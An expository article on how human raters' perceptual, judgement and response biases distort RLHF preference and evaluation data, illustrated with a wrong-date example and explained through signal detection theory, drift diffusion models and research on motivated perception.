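# Biased perception in human raters and its effect on reward-model and evaluation data

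## What a rater's label records

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to label, score or compare outputs, usually for pay. These people are called raters, annotators or graders. Developers use their ratings to train models and to compare finished ones. Both uses assume that the rater took in what the output contained and then gave an honest opinion of it. Raters sometimes hurry or click what they think the client wants, so their ratings don't reflect an honest opinion. But even honest raters can overlook or misunderstand part of an output, and if some kinds of output cause this more often than others, the ratings will be biased.

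### From instructions to reward model

The usual procedure for language models, the systems behind chatbots, is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published more than 40,000 comparisons collected for the chip maker NVIDIA in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, along with the raters' guidelines, so readers can follow one item from start to finish.

The rater sees a prompt, usually one that a real user typed to a chatbot, and answers from two different models. The rater first discards items unfit for rating, such as requests for medical advice. For the rest, the rater scores each answer on five scales, including correctness, clarity and overall helpfulness, and ticks boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information. The rater then compares the answers on a six-step scale from "the first is much better" to "the second is much better", or marks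 that neither is valid, and adds a sentence or two of justification. Raters may look facts up with a search engine but may not consult an AI model. Three to five people rate each item separately. For each item, Wang and colleagues took the three choices that were closest together, discarded the item if those differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them.

Preference data records which answer a rater chose as better. A developer uses it to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, using a formula that turns the gap between two scores into the odds of one answer beating the other. The developer then uses the reward model to train the language model. In each round, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores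 them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this procedure at OpenAI, where about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, over some 33,000 prompts.

Training data leaves out much of what the rater knew. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that developers who collect finely graded choices have still reduced them to a binary signal before training. He also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the other one.

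The same kind of choice also decides which system counts as better. The public site Arena asks visitors to pick between two answers. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT, the model they had trained, mainly by measuring how often raters preferred its answers to those of a baseline model. OpenAI worried that InstructGPT might have learned only the taste of its own contractors, so it hired other raters who had contributed nothing to the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is a fair check on individual taste, but it would not detect an error that most people would overlook.

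Raters who work quickly are likely to overlook things. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 raters over 2,100 judgements in each of two datasets and found that they spent a mean of 56 or 57 seconds of active work per item. The average HelpSteer3 item, including the earlier conversation and both answers, is about 6,000 characters, or roughly a thousand words. Nobody could read all of that in a minute, though NVIDIA's raters had more forms to fill in than these raters and no doubt took longer.

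### Four raters and a wrong date

Suppose a prompt asks for a short account of the Suez Canal. Answer A is fluent and confident, but its last sentence gives the canal's opening year as 1859, when digging began, instead of 1869. Answer B is plainer and slightly hedged, but it has the right date. Four raters all choose A.

Four raters chose answer A over answer B for different reasons, but their rows in the dataset are identical. A gives a date that is wrong by ten years. The first rater made up her mind halfway through A and never read the date. The second read it and thought it was correct. The third noticed the error but considered it minor beside A's better explanation. The fourth also noticed it and privately preferred B, but chose A because the people running the project seemed to want confident, polished answers.

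Survey researchers met this problem long before chatbots, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) argues that ratings are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, gives four steps for a respondent who takes the task seriously: interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgement, and translate the judgement into one of the available options. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, reviews how each step can add its own measurement error. A rater has the material on the screen, so they look at it instead of searching memory. The steps then become sampling (what the rater looks at), reading (what the rater takes it to be or say), judgement (how good it seems) and report (the label the rater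 gives).

| What happened to the wrong date | Stage | Name, if it happens systematically | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater never read it | Sampling | Perceptual bias | A is better |
| The rater read it and took it as right | Reading | Perceptual bias | A is better |
| The rater saw the error and thought it minor | Judgement | Judgement bias, or a difference of value | A is better |
| The rater saw the error and clicked the expected label | Report | Response bias | A is better |

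A perceptual bias is a systematic distortion at the sampling or reading stage. Judgement bias distorts how a rater values an answer they have perceived correctly. Response bias is a tendency to give one label rather than another, whatever the rater perceived. The standard example is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. Across ten studies that Krosnick cites, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite.

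HelpSteer3 may contain a response bias too. Raters from the contractor Scale AI mostly called one answer plainly "better", whereas ratings from another firm, Translated, clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that one firm trained its raters to commit to a clear preference more readily than the other did, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

Raters do stop reading early. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 prompts with paired answers, so that 300 paid raters had to pass the mouse over the words to uncover them. On average the raters dwelt on 55% of the words in the answers. Readers normally skip words like "the", but the skipped words were concentrated towards the ends of answers, where the Suez date sits. Raters also skipped more of the answer they went on to reject. They may have stopped because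 they could already tell it was worse, which is de Langis and colleagues' guess, or the answer may have lost because its merits came late. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 participants and also found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred answers.

Reading on a blurred screen is unusual, and the sample left out the longest tenth of the items, so ordinary tasks probably contain more text to skip. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had covered no less of the text than pairs who agreed, and they take this as a sign that skimming need not harm quality. But agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because two raters who both skip the last sentence can agree about an answer whose only mistake is there.

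The same recordings show that raters move back and forth between the stages, with a half-formed judgement influencing where they look. In 54% of trials they went back to something they had already read, most often the answer they ended up choosing, apparently for a last check.

### What it can mean to "perceive" a text

It is fairly clear what it means to misperceive a photograph or a voice, but less clear for text, where readers can go wrong in several ways. They may skip a word or misread it, seeing 1869 where the page has 1859 because they expect 1869. They may read every word correctly but misunderstand the sentence, or take a neutral remark as hostile. They may also understand the sentence but fail to notice something about it, such as that it is false.

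Perception in the narrow sense covers only the reading stage, which is the sensory and interpretive processing of material the rater has looked at. In the wide sense, it covers everything before judgement, including where the rater looked. The rater who skipped the date had a perceptual failure only in the wide sense, because she never saw the words and so couldn't have misread them. Psychologists disagree about whether wishes and expectations can alter perception in the narrow sense, but people look selectively whether or not they can.

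The rater who believed the date is hard to classify. If he simply did not know when the canal opened, his mistake was due to ignorance, not biased perception. It was due to bias if the assured tone of answer A led him to accept a date that he would have queried in a more hesitant answer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that paid raters miss more factual errors in assertive answers. A sceptic can still call this a judgement about credibility. We class it as an error of reading because the rater's belief that the date is right is part of how he understands the answer, and he forms it before asking how good the answer is. The line between reading and judging is partly a convention, and a label alone never shows which kind of mistake the rater made.

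Raters can also misread the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had not written the prompts, so a contractor could misjudge what the user wanted.

### Why the stage matters

More people tell survey interviewers that they voted than official records show. Researchers had long attributed this to respondents wanting to look good, but Krosnick recounts that attempts to make people comfortable admitting they had not voted didn't reduce the false claims. In an experiment still unpublished when he wrote, warning people about confused memories and encouraging them to think carefully did reduce them, and it helped more the longer ago the election was. He concludes only that honest mistakes explain part of the over-reporting, and the experiment concerns memory rather than perception, but it shows that making it easier to tell the truth doesn't help people who already believe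 they are telling it.

Instructions to be honest, or a bonus for matching an expert's label, mainly change what raters report. They should help with the rater who saw the mistake and clicked A anyway. The rater who thought 1859 was correct is already honest. A bonus might lead him to look up the date, but only if he already had some reason to doubt it. It might also get the rater who stopped early to read to the end. The rater who thought the mistake was minor needs a clearer rule about how much factual errors count, or possibly no correction at all.

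Asking raters to explain their labels helps only partly. NVIDIA's tick-box for incorrect information would identify a rater who saw the error and thought it minor, but a rater who skipped the date and one who believed it would both leave the box empty. Raters' later recollections are also doubtful evidence. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to detect that someone had swapped their recorded preferences. If people do not notice that a choice is not their own, their explanation of it will not reliably show whether they skipped the error, believed it or thought it minor.

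Even a clean experiment may not show which stage of labeling produced a difference. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 raters label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, randomly assigning each rater to one of five screen layouts. When both questions shared a screen, raters marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. When they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language, they marked 33.5%. Models trained on the five sets of labels made different predictions. The layout caused the difference, but it could have done so at the report stage, because a shared screen lets a rater tick one box and move on. It could also have acted earlier, because a rater looking for one thing at a time reads differently.

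### Bias, noise and differences of value

Noise is error that varies from rater to rater and from one occasion to the next, in no particular direction, so averaging over more raters reduces it. Bias is error that raters share, and averaging does not reduce it. If rater *i* gives the score *q* + *b* + *e*ᵢ, where *q* is the true quality, *b* the shared error and *e*ᵢ the rater's own random error, the average over many raters approaches *q* + *b*.

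A majority vote can make errors more likely when raters share a bias. Suppose five raters each have a 30% chance of missing a wrong date, independently of one another. The majority will miss it about 16% of the time, so voting helps. If a confident tone raises each rater's chance to 70%, the majority will miss it about 84% of the time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for instability among raters who had scored an identical exchange more than once. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100, on a hundred-point scale, to an exchange in which the user typed "Hello" and the model returned the greeting. Of the 44 repeats that differed by 15 points or more, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, where the rater had no opinion to record, and 14 as constructed preferences, which the rater formed on the spot from whatever stood out. Four were measurement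 artifacts. One of these looks like a failure of perception. A rater gave scores of 1 and 47 on separate occasions to an answer that merely repeated the prompt, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the 47 came from careless reading. They assigned the classes based on their own reading of the content, and the proportions describe only inconsistent ratings.

Less consistent raters can also score systematically higher or lower than others. In a second dataset, where raters scored prompts for harmfulness, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower, and leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of that gap may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly every prompt at the top has little room to be inconsistent.

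Raters who disagree because their values differ are not making errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that even truthfulness, which nearly everyone says they want, covers conflicting definitions. A rater who considers an account truthful if its general picture is sound can see the wrong date, weigh it, and reasonably choose answer A. Raters may also interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Showing raters the same items again will not reveal these differences, because each rater is consistent, nor will it reveal a rater who misses the same error every time.

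Wang and colleagues discarded items on which raters strongly disagreed, and give two possible reasons for the disagreement: the task was too subjective, or raters had missed something important. Discarding these items therefore removes both clashes of values and missed errors, but it keeps any item on which every rater missed the same thing. Agreement in the published data is high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and four raters who all preferred the answer with 1859 in it would raise that figure.

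## Measuring whether a bias lies in seeing or in answering

A team can find an error that every rater misses only if someone already knows the error is there. The team could plant a false date in some answers, leave others free of errors, and ask raters whether each answer contains a mistake. Every answer then has a reference label, which records the truth as known from planting the error or from careful expert checking.

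The two standard psychological models for verdicts of this kind are signal detection theory, which uses only the verdicts, and the drift diffusion model, which also uses the time each verdict took. Researchers have often used them to decide whether a bias affects what people perceive or only how they answer. The models can separate how well people tell items apart from how far they lean towards one verdict, but that lean can come from perception as well as from how people answer.

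### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

In signal detection theory, a verdict is a decision based on noisy evidence. Each answer gives the rater a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Answers with an error leave a stronger impression on average, but sometimes a true date looks odd or a false one looks fine. Plotted by strength, the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for answers with an error and one for answers without. The rater flags an answer when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, stresses that a rater who flags an error-free answer in this model did get the impression that it was wrong, and was not guessing at random.

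The calculation needs two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty answers that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of error-free answers that the rater flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1, one standard deviation above the middle. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

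Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the rater cannot tell faulty answers from sound ones. The criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the curves is c. When c is positive, the rater needs more evidence than the midpoint represents before flagging an answer, and less when c is negative. Some published versions of the formula for c omit the minus sign, which reverses the sign of the result.

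Wixted shows why an accuracy score can mislead. One person recognises 84% of the faces they saw earlier and wrongly says they recognise 16% of new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also says they recognise 50% of the new ones. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person is more willing to say they recognise a face.

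The test has to include both faulty and sound answers, because a rater who flagged everything would get a perfect score on a test with only faulty ones. Wixted complains that researchers still often use only one kind of item.

### Two ways to lose the same hits

Suppose raters check 200 answers written in a neutral tone and 200 in a confident tone, and half the answers in each group contain a planted error. Confident tone is a possible confounding feature because it may change the verdict without changing whether the answer is right. The table gives invented results for the neutral answers and two possible outcomes for the confident ones.

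| Answers | H | F | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Confident, case A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Confident, case B | 0.60 | 0.07 | 76.5% | 1.73 | 0.61 |

In both cases raters catch 60 of the 100 errors in confident answers, instead of 80. A team that counted only missed errors would see no difference between the cases. In case A, raters still flag 20 sound answers, so they have become worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones. In case B, they flag only 7 and d′ is as high as before, so they have become more reluctant to flag anything.

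If the criterion moved back to the midpoint, the hit rate would return to 0.81 in case B but rise to only 0.71 in case A. By this calculation, lost discrimination accounts for about 9 of the 20 missing hits in case A and none in case B.

The split in case A depends on treating the midpoint between the two curves as neutral. If the threshold is instead measured from the centre of the curve for error-free answers, it equals −z(F), which is 0.84 for neutral answers, 0.84 in case A and 1.48 in case B. The raters in case A may therefore have kept the same threshold. The errors may have looked less wrong to them, which brought the two curves closer together, moved the midpoint and so changed c.

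Case A could also come from skipping. Suppose that in a third of the faulty confident answers, raters skip the sentence with the error and flag the answer only as often as they flag sound ones. They read the other two thirds as well as they read neutral text. The hit rate is then ⅔ × 0.80 + ⅓ × 0.20 = 0.60, with false alarms still at 0.20. These are the figures for case A, even though no rater misread anything. A lower d′ therefore doesn't show whether the failure came at the sampling stage or the reading stage.

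If raters also report how sure they are, each level of confidence can serve as a separate criterion with its own H and F. Plotting these pairs gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, whose shape can be used to test whether the two bell curves are equally wide, as the formulas above assume. Skipping would leave a group of faulty answers that look just like sound ones, which would change the shape of the bell curve for faulty answers, whereas a general weakening of the evidence would only shift it. Wixted recommends the area under the ROC curve as a measure of discrimination because it does not depend on the exact shape of the distributions.

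These measurements take a lot of data. With ten error-free confident answers, we would expect two false alarms in case A and fewer than one in case B, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. *Does sadness impair color perception?* similarly criticizes an experiment for testing each participant only twice on each stimulus. With so few trials, nobody could tell whether sad people saw blue and yellow less well or were just less inclined to press the blue and yellow buttons.

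Small samples also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, which have no finite z-score. Researchers usually correct this by counting half an error, so that 25 hits out of 25 become a rate of 0.98. Wixted accepts this correction for a few participants, but would rather change the experiment if many have extreme rates.

### Adding the time a verdict takes

In the drift diffusion model, a rater builds up evidence moment by moment until there is enough for a verdict. Imagine a running total, *y*, that starts somewhere between two boundaries. Evidence of an error pushes it up and evidence of soundness pushes it down, with random jitter throughout. When the total reaches the upper boundary, the rater decides "error", and when it reaches the lower one, "no error". The change in the total over a very short time *dt* is

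*dy* = (*s*·*v* + *k*)·*dt* + σ·*dW*

Here *s* is +1 if the answer contains an error and −1 if it does not. The drift rate, *v*, measures how fast evidence builds up in the correct direction, and is similar to d′. The term σ·*dW* is random noise. The drift bias, *k*, is a push that is the same for every answer, whether or not it contains an error.

The lower boundary lies at 0 and the upper at *a*, so *a* is the boundary separation. A rater with a larger *a* waits for more evidence and is slower but more accurate. An unbiased total starts halfway, at *a*/2. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* divides the recorded response time into the time to take in the item, decide, and make the movement that gives the response.

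A rater may lean towards "no error" because the total starts nearer the lower boundary or because the drift bias pushes it downwards throughout. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* points out that both mechanisms can produce the same shares of choices and differ only in the pattern of response times.

The planted-error example takes this form with σ = 1, *a* = 2 and *v* = 0.69. Without bias, the model gives the hit and false-alarm rates for neutral answers. The other two rows of the table show a lower starting point and a negative drift bias, each large enough to reduce the hit rate to 0.60. The times are mean decision times for faulty answers, in seconds.

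| Bias | H | F | Time to decide "error" | Time to decide "no error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start at 1.00) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Start at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.07 | 0.57 |
| Drift bias of −0.49 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Both biases produce the same hit and false-alarm rates, close to those in case B, so the verdicts alone can't distinguish them, but response times can. With a lower starting point, raters take less time to miss an error than to catch one, whereas with a drift bias, both verdicts on a faulty answer take equally long.

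A head start is a fixed amount, so it matters most in fast decisions, before much evidence has come in. A drift bias adds a little at every moment, so it affects slow decisions too. *Dynamic modulation of decision biases by brainstem arousal systems* shows one participant who said "yes" more often when highly aroused, although their most common response time hardly changed. This pattern fits a drift bias.

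Researchers have tended to interpret a shifted starting point as a bias in answering and a drift bias as a change in perception. They reason that a person can lean towards a button before anything appears, whereas a drift bias operates while the evidence is coming in.

### Fitting the two biases against each other

*Action Biases Perceptual Decisions Toward Expected Outcomes* (Yon, Zainzinger and colleagues, 2020) used this reasoning to test whether people see what they expect their own movements to cause. Participants tapped with their index or middle finger while watching a hand on a screen. On half the trials, one of the on-screen fingers moved as they tapped, and the movement was shown for 17 milliseconds before another image covered it. Participants then said whether a particular finger had moved. The on-screen finger was no more likely to match their own than not, but participants had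 learned to expect a match from a lifetime of watching their own hands.

In the first experiment, 24 people were more inclined to report movement in the finger that matched their own. Their d′ was also slightly higher for that finger, at 1.42 against 1.28. Yon and colleagues suspected that this was because people were paying more attention to it. They ran two more experiments, with 24 and 48 new participants, in which an arrow indicated which finger the question would probably be about. People were still more inclined to report the expected movement, but the difference in d′ was no longer significant. The combined data from these 72 people favoured no difference in d′ by a factor of nearly five.

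Yon and colleagues then fitted versions of the diffusion model in which the starting point, the drift bias, both or neither could differ between expected and unexpected movements. The drift-bias version fitted better than the starting-point version in all three experiments, and better than the version in which both could differ in the second and third. They conclude that expectation biased the sensory evidence rather than a later decision.

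The evidence for that conclusion is moderate. The estimated probability that the drift bias was higher for expected movements was 0.82, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three experiments. Yon and colleagues also report correlations of −0.86 to −0.97 between each person's change in drift bias and change in c. But both changes are estimated largely from the same choices, so a close match is unsurprising.

Instructions can produce the same result. In *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* (2019), Kloosterman, de Gee and colleagues had 16 people watch a rapid stream of line patterns and press a button when a square appeared. In some nine-minute blocks, participants were told to detect as many squares as possible, and they lost money for misses. In others, they were told to press only when really certain, and they lost money for false alarms. They pressed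 more readily in the first kind of block, where their c was −0.13, than in the second, where it was 0.73. Their d′ changed less, from 2.0 to 2.31.

Again, the drift bias explained the shift better than the starting point did, in 15 of the 16 participants. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the drift-bias model scored 7926 and the starting-point model 7938. The advantage is statistically strong, but Kloosterman and colleagues say that to the naked eye both models fit the individual response times about equally well. The experiment also recorded no response times for decisions that there was no square, because participants pressed nothing in those cases. The model could use only the number of those decisions.

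### What a changed number can mean

Yon and colleagues treat a drift bias as a sign of altered sensory evidence, but Kloosterman and colleagues produced one by telling people how cautious to be. One explanation is that the drift bias is not specific to perception. People might gather evidence normally but give more weight to whatever supports the better-rewarded answer. Another is that people can deliberately change how their senses respond. Kloosterman and colleagues favour this explanation because brain recordings showed stronger activity over the visual cortex when the drift bias was larger. This correlation can't show whether the squares looked any different.

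Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, give two further reasons to doubt that a change in drift reflects a change in perception. A response bias that grows during a decision can look like a change in drift. Drift also changes with reward in tasks where people choose a movement without making a perceptual judgement. Wolf and colleagues therefore used eye movements as a separate check on perception.

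The signal detection measure c has the same problem. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, illustrates it with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer with outward-pointing tails than with inward-pointing ones. Suppose a person sorts lines of 5 and 7 centimetres, calling a line "long" if it looks longer than 6, and the noise in perceived length has a standard deviation of 1.2 centimetres. If the tails make both lines look 0.8 centimetres longer, the person says "long" more often for both. The lines still differ by 2 centimetres in perceived length, so d′ stays at 1.67, while c moves from 0 to −0.67. Someone who saw the lines correctly but lowered the cut-off to 5.2 centimetres would produce the same d′ and c.

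A pure illusion would therefore change c but not d′. Witt and colleagues list several published studies that took this pattern as proof that an effect was not perceptual.

They allow an exception for tasks in which the comparison trials contain nothing, such as a blank screen. An illusion cannot alter a blank screen, so it affects only the trials with a signal and changes d′. (It also changes c under the formula used here, as in case A.) Planted-error tests do not qualify, because even an error-free answer is full of dates and claims, and a confident tone could make these look sounder along with the planted error. Case B is therefore what one would expect whether a confident tone made raters demand more evidence before flagging an answer or made everything in the answer look more believable.

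Specialists disagree even about simple cases. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who watches for faint lights in a dark room and reports more of them once he is fined for each miss. In a survey of consciousness researchers, about two thirds thought he would not actually see more lights, and a quarter thought he definitely would.

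Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues used a more direct measure in their own experiments, which had 505 participants. On some trials participants said whether a faint striped patch had appeared, and on others they turned a mouse wheel until a second patch looked like the first. People said "present" more often when a dot drew their attention to the right place, when a high proportion of trials had a patch, or when misses carried heavier penalties. Only the dot changed how strong the patch looked on trials where people reproduced one. The other two changed how often people reproduced a patch at all, which the researchers class as a decision effect. When they removed the yes-or-no question, that effect disappeared from the reproductions.

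By this measure, the shift in c was perceptual in one condition and non-perceptual in two. Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple patterns with one adjustable feature. For text, the nearest equivalent might be to ask a rater what date the answer gave before asking whether it was right.

The timing of a manipulation can also help show whether a bias lies in seeing or in answering. *The left inferior frontal gyrus is involved in adjusting response bias* (Reckless, Ousdal and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 24 people saw six drawings for about a quarter of a second and had to say whether one was an animal. After the drawings disappeared, a coin showed whether money was at stake. The response criterion, c, fell from 0.25 to 0.08 when people could win money and from 0.31 to 0.13 when they could lose it. The change in sensitivity, d′, was not significant.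 The money could not have affected where people looked, though it might have affected how they interpreted what they remembered.

Participants also rated how much they had changed their strategy for money, and these ratings did not correlate with the shift in c. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result is another reason not to rely on raters' accounts of how they decided.

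### What a labelling platform would have to record

To apply signal detection theory, a platform needs a separate question about errors, reference labels showing which answers contain them, and enough error-free answers to estimate the false-alarm rate. It needs all three for both confident and neutral answers. NVIDIA's tick-box for incorrect information, described earlier, is close to such a question. Without independent checks of the answers, though, a ticked box could be a hit or a false alarm, and an empty one could be a miss or a correct rejection.

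The diffusion model also needs to know how long each verdict took, and it suits only some tasks. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters* lists its main assumptions: evidence accumulates continuously, the decision has a single stage, the parameters stay constant, and responses are fast. Rating a long answer breaks most of these assumptions. Raters take about a minute, and de Langis and colleagues found that they often go back to reread. Most of the recorded time would be reading time, which the model treats as separate from the decision.

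The time at which a response is recorded also matters. *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience* reports that a task had to be redesigned because a short delay between the stimulus and the question had erased the response-time patterns that the model depends on. A form that records only the submission time, after the rater has filled in five scales and a written justification, would lose those patterns too.

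The number of trials needed is another obstacle. Kloosterman and colleagues collected between 543 and 1,391 trials per person in each condition. At 57 seconds an item, a thousand items would take a rater about 16 hours. Yon and colleagues used only 200 to 320 trials per person by estimating individual and group parameters together, but even that would take three to five hours at the same pace. The model is more practical for quick checks of single sentences than for ordinary rating work.

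Pairwise preferences do not provide the data either model requires, because they have no reference label against which to count hits or false alarms.

Wixted recommends forced choice in the laboratory as a way to avoid the criterion, because the participant picks whichever item gives the stronger signal. But if one answer is confident and the other hesitant, tone can influence the choice along with the error. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* concludes from the same problem in animal experiments that a simple two-way choice cannot separate a perceptual bias from a decision bias. An earlier version of the paper, *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, explains that two or more conditions can separate them if the experimenter knows how the biases in those conditions are related. With confident and neutral answers, the obvious assumption would be that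 raters use the same criterion for both, but whether they do is what the experiment is meant to find out.

Adding response times to preferences would not show whether a bias lies in seeing or in answering either. *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain* applies a diffusion model to people's choices between things they like and the times they take to choose. The drift in this model comes from the difference in value between the options. A drift towards confident answers could therefore mean that raters overlooked the errors in them, or that they saw the errors and still liked those answers better.

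## Whether wishes and expectations change what people see

Verdicts and response times alone can't show that a bias changed what somebody saw, so psychologists have looked for other kinds of evidence. They mostly argue about motivated perception, the claim that wanting something to be true can make it look true. Some say the same of beliefs and expectations. If these claims are right, a rater who hopes or expects that an answer is sound could read the same words as a more neutral rater and see something different.

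The dispute goes back to 1947, when Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than worthless cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than wealthy children did. Many similar reports followed, in a movement called the New Look. Firestone and Scholl (2015) recount in *Cognition does not affect perception* that later researchers could reproduce the coin effect only when people judged the coins from memory, and that the movement faded. The idea has since revived, and Firestone and Scholl counted more than 160 papers since 1995 claiming that a desire, mood, intention or belief had changed what people saw.

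### Reporting the picture that pays

In 2006 Balcetis and Dunning published experiments that both sides still argue about. They told participants they would get a pleasant or an unpleasant food afterwards, depending on whether they saw a farm animal or a sea creature. The key drawing can look like either a donkey or a seal, and most people reported the animal that went with the pleasant food. Balcetis and Dunning found the same with a figure that can be read as the letter B or the number 13.

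People in these experiments had a reason to name the better-rewarded animal regardless of what they saw. Leong and colleagues (2019) removed that reason. They showed 30 people in a brain scanner pictures that blended a face with a scene, and paid them 10 cents each time they correctly said which of the two was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate or opponent bet 40 cents on "face" or "scene". Participants won 40 cents if the teammate's bet was right and lost 40 cents if it was wrong, and the reverse applied to the opponent's bets. The bet payments depended only on the picture, so a biased answer could only reduce a participant's earnings.

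Participants were biased anyway, saying "scene" more often when a teammate had bet on a scene and less often when an opponent had. The opponent's bets had the opposite effect, so participants weren't simply repeating a word they had just read. More biased participants earned less (correlation of −0.49). Another 28 people tested outside the scanner showed the same bias.

Leong and colleagues then fitted the drift diffusion model. The best-fitting version allowed wishes to shift both the starting point and the drift rate. It scored 12,535 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 12,546 for drift rate alone, 12,619 for starting point alone and 12,735 for neither. The data therefore strongly support a bias in the drift rate, with weaker support for an additional shift in the starting point.

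Leong and colleagues used brain scans to test whether the drift bias was perceptual. They trained a program to estimate, from activity in the visual cortex, whether a person was seeing a face or a scene. For the same mixture, the program's estimate shifted towards "scene" when the person wanted to see a scene. The average shift was small and only just significant (p = 0.040), but people with a larger shift also gave more biased answers, with a correlation of 0.69. A person's drift bias predicted the size of this shift, but their starting-point bias did not. The starting-point bias was correlated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. On trials where people went on to give the answer they wanted, this activity was already higher two seconds before the picture appeared.

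Leong's experiment is probably the best single piece of evidence for motivated perception, because the payments, the model and the brain recordings all support the same conclusion. A review, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, also concludes that motivation biases both perception and action, through separate brain systems. However, each picture in Leong's experiment stayed on the screen for four seconds, long enough to look at several parts of it.

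### The six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl don't deny that wishes affect what we see in some sense, since anybody who wants darkness can close their eyes. They deny that wishes or beliefs change how the visual system processes what reaches it. They argue that every study claiming such an effect falls into at least one of six pitfalls:

1. Researchers look only for results that would confirm the effect, and never test a case where it should be absent.
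2. They mistake a change in judgement for a change in perception.
3. Participants guess the purpose of the experiment and adjust their answers.
4. The pictures being compared differ in simple visual features, such as shading.
5. Participants look at, or attend to, different things.
6. The effect lies in memory, which people need in order to recognise what they see.

Firestone and Scholl cite experiments that re-examined published effects and found other causes. In one published study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light ball did. Other researchers repeated the study, asking some participants how far away the target visually appeared and others how far away they felt it was, taking nonvisual factors into account. Only the second group showed the effect, so they had probably inferred that the target was far away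 because it was hard to reach.

In another experiment, people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. The effect disappeared when experimenters told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment. When asked what the study was about, many participants guessed correctly, and only they had overestimated the slope.

In a well-known pair of photographs, a Black face looks darker than a White face although their average brightness is the same. The shading of the photographs is enough to produce this difference. When Firestone and Scholl blurred the photographs until most observers thought both faces were of the same race, those observers still judged the image made from the Black face to be darker. Many authors had taken the original difference as proof that racial categories alter perception, and race might still add to it in the unblurred versions.

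Readers can't see most of the other reported effects for themselves. In one experiment, people judged a grey picture of a banana to be more than 20% yellow, supposedly because they expect bananas to be yellow. Firestone and Scholl predict that anyone who looks at such a picture will just see grey, even though a difference that large should be easy to notice.

Firestone's *Précis of “Cognition does not affect perception”* discusses an experiment in which people recognised briefly flashed words better if the words concerned morality. The moral words included "law", "justice" and "crime", which are related to each other, while the other words, such as "steel" and "tired", were not. Reading one word makes related words easier to recognise, so the effect may have come from memory rather than from the moral words looking clearer.

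These retests are strong evidence against the effects they examined. Firestone goes further and claims that the six pitfalls account for every such effect reported. That is an extrapolation, because researchers have retested only a small share of the hundreds of published effects. Firestone and Scholl admit that the evidence is thinnest for the pitfall about attention, which matters most for Balcetis and Dunning's work.

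### The El Greco test

The first pitfall led Firestone and Scholl to a test that applies to many kinds of perception. El Greco painted unusually long figures, but not because an eye defect stretched everything he saw, as people once supposed. The defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so he would have had to paint a figure in its normal proportions to make it look as long as the real one.

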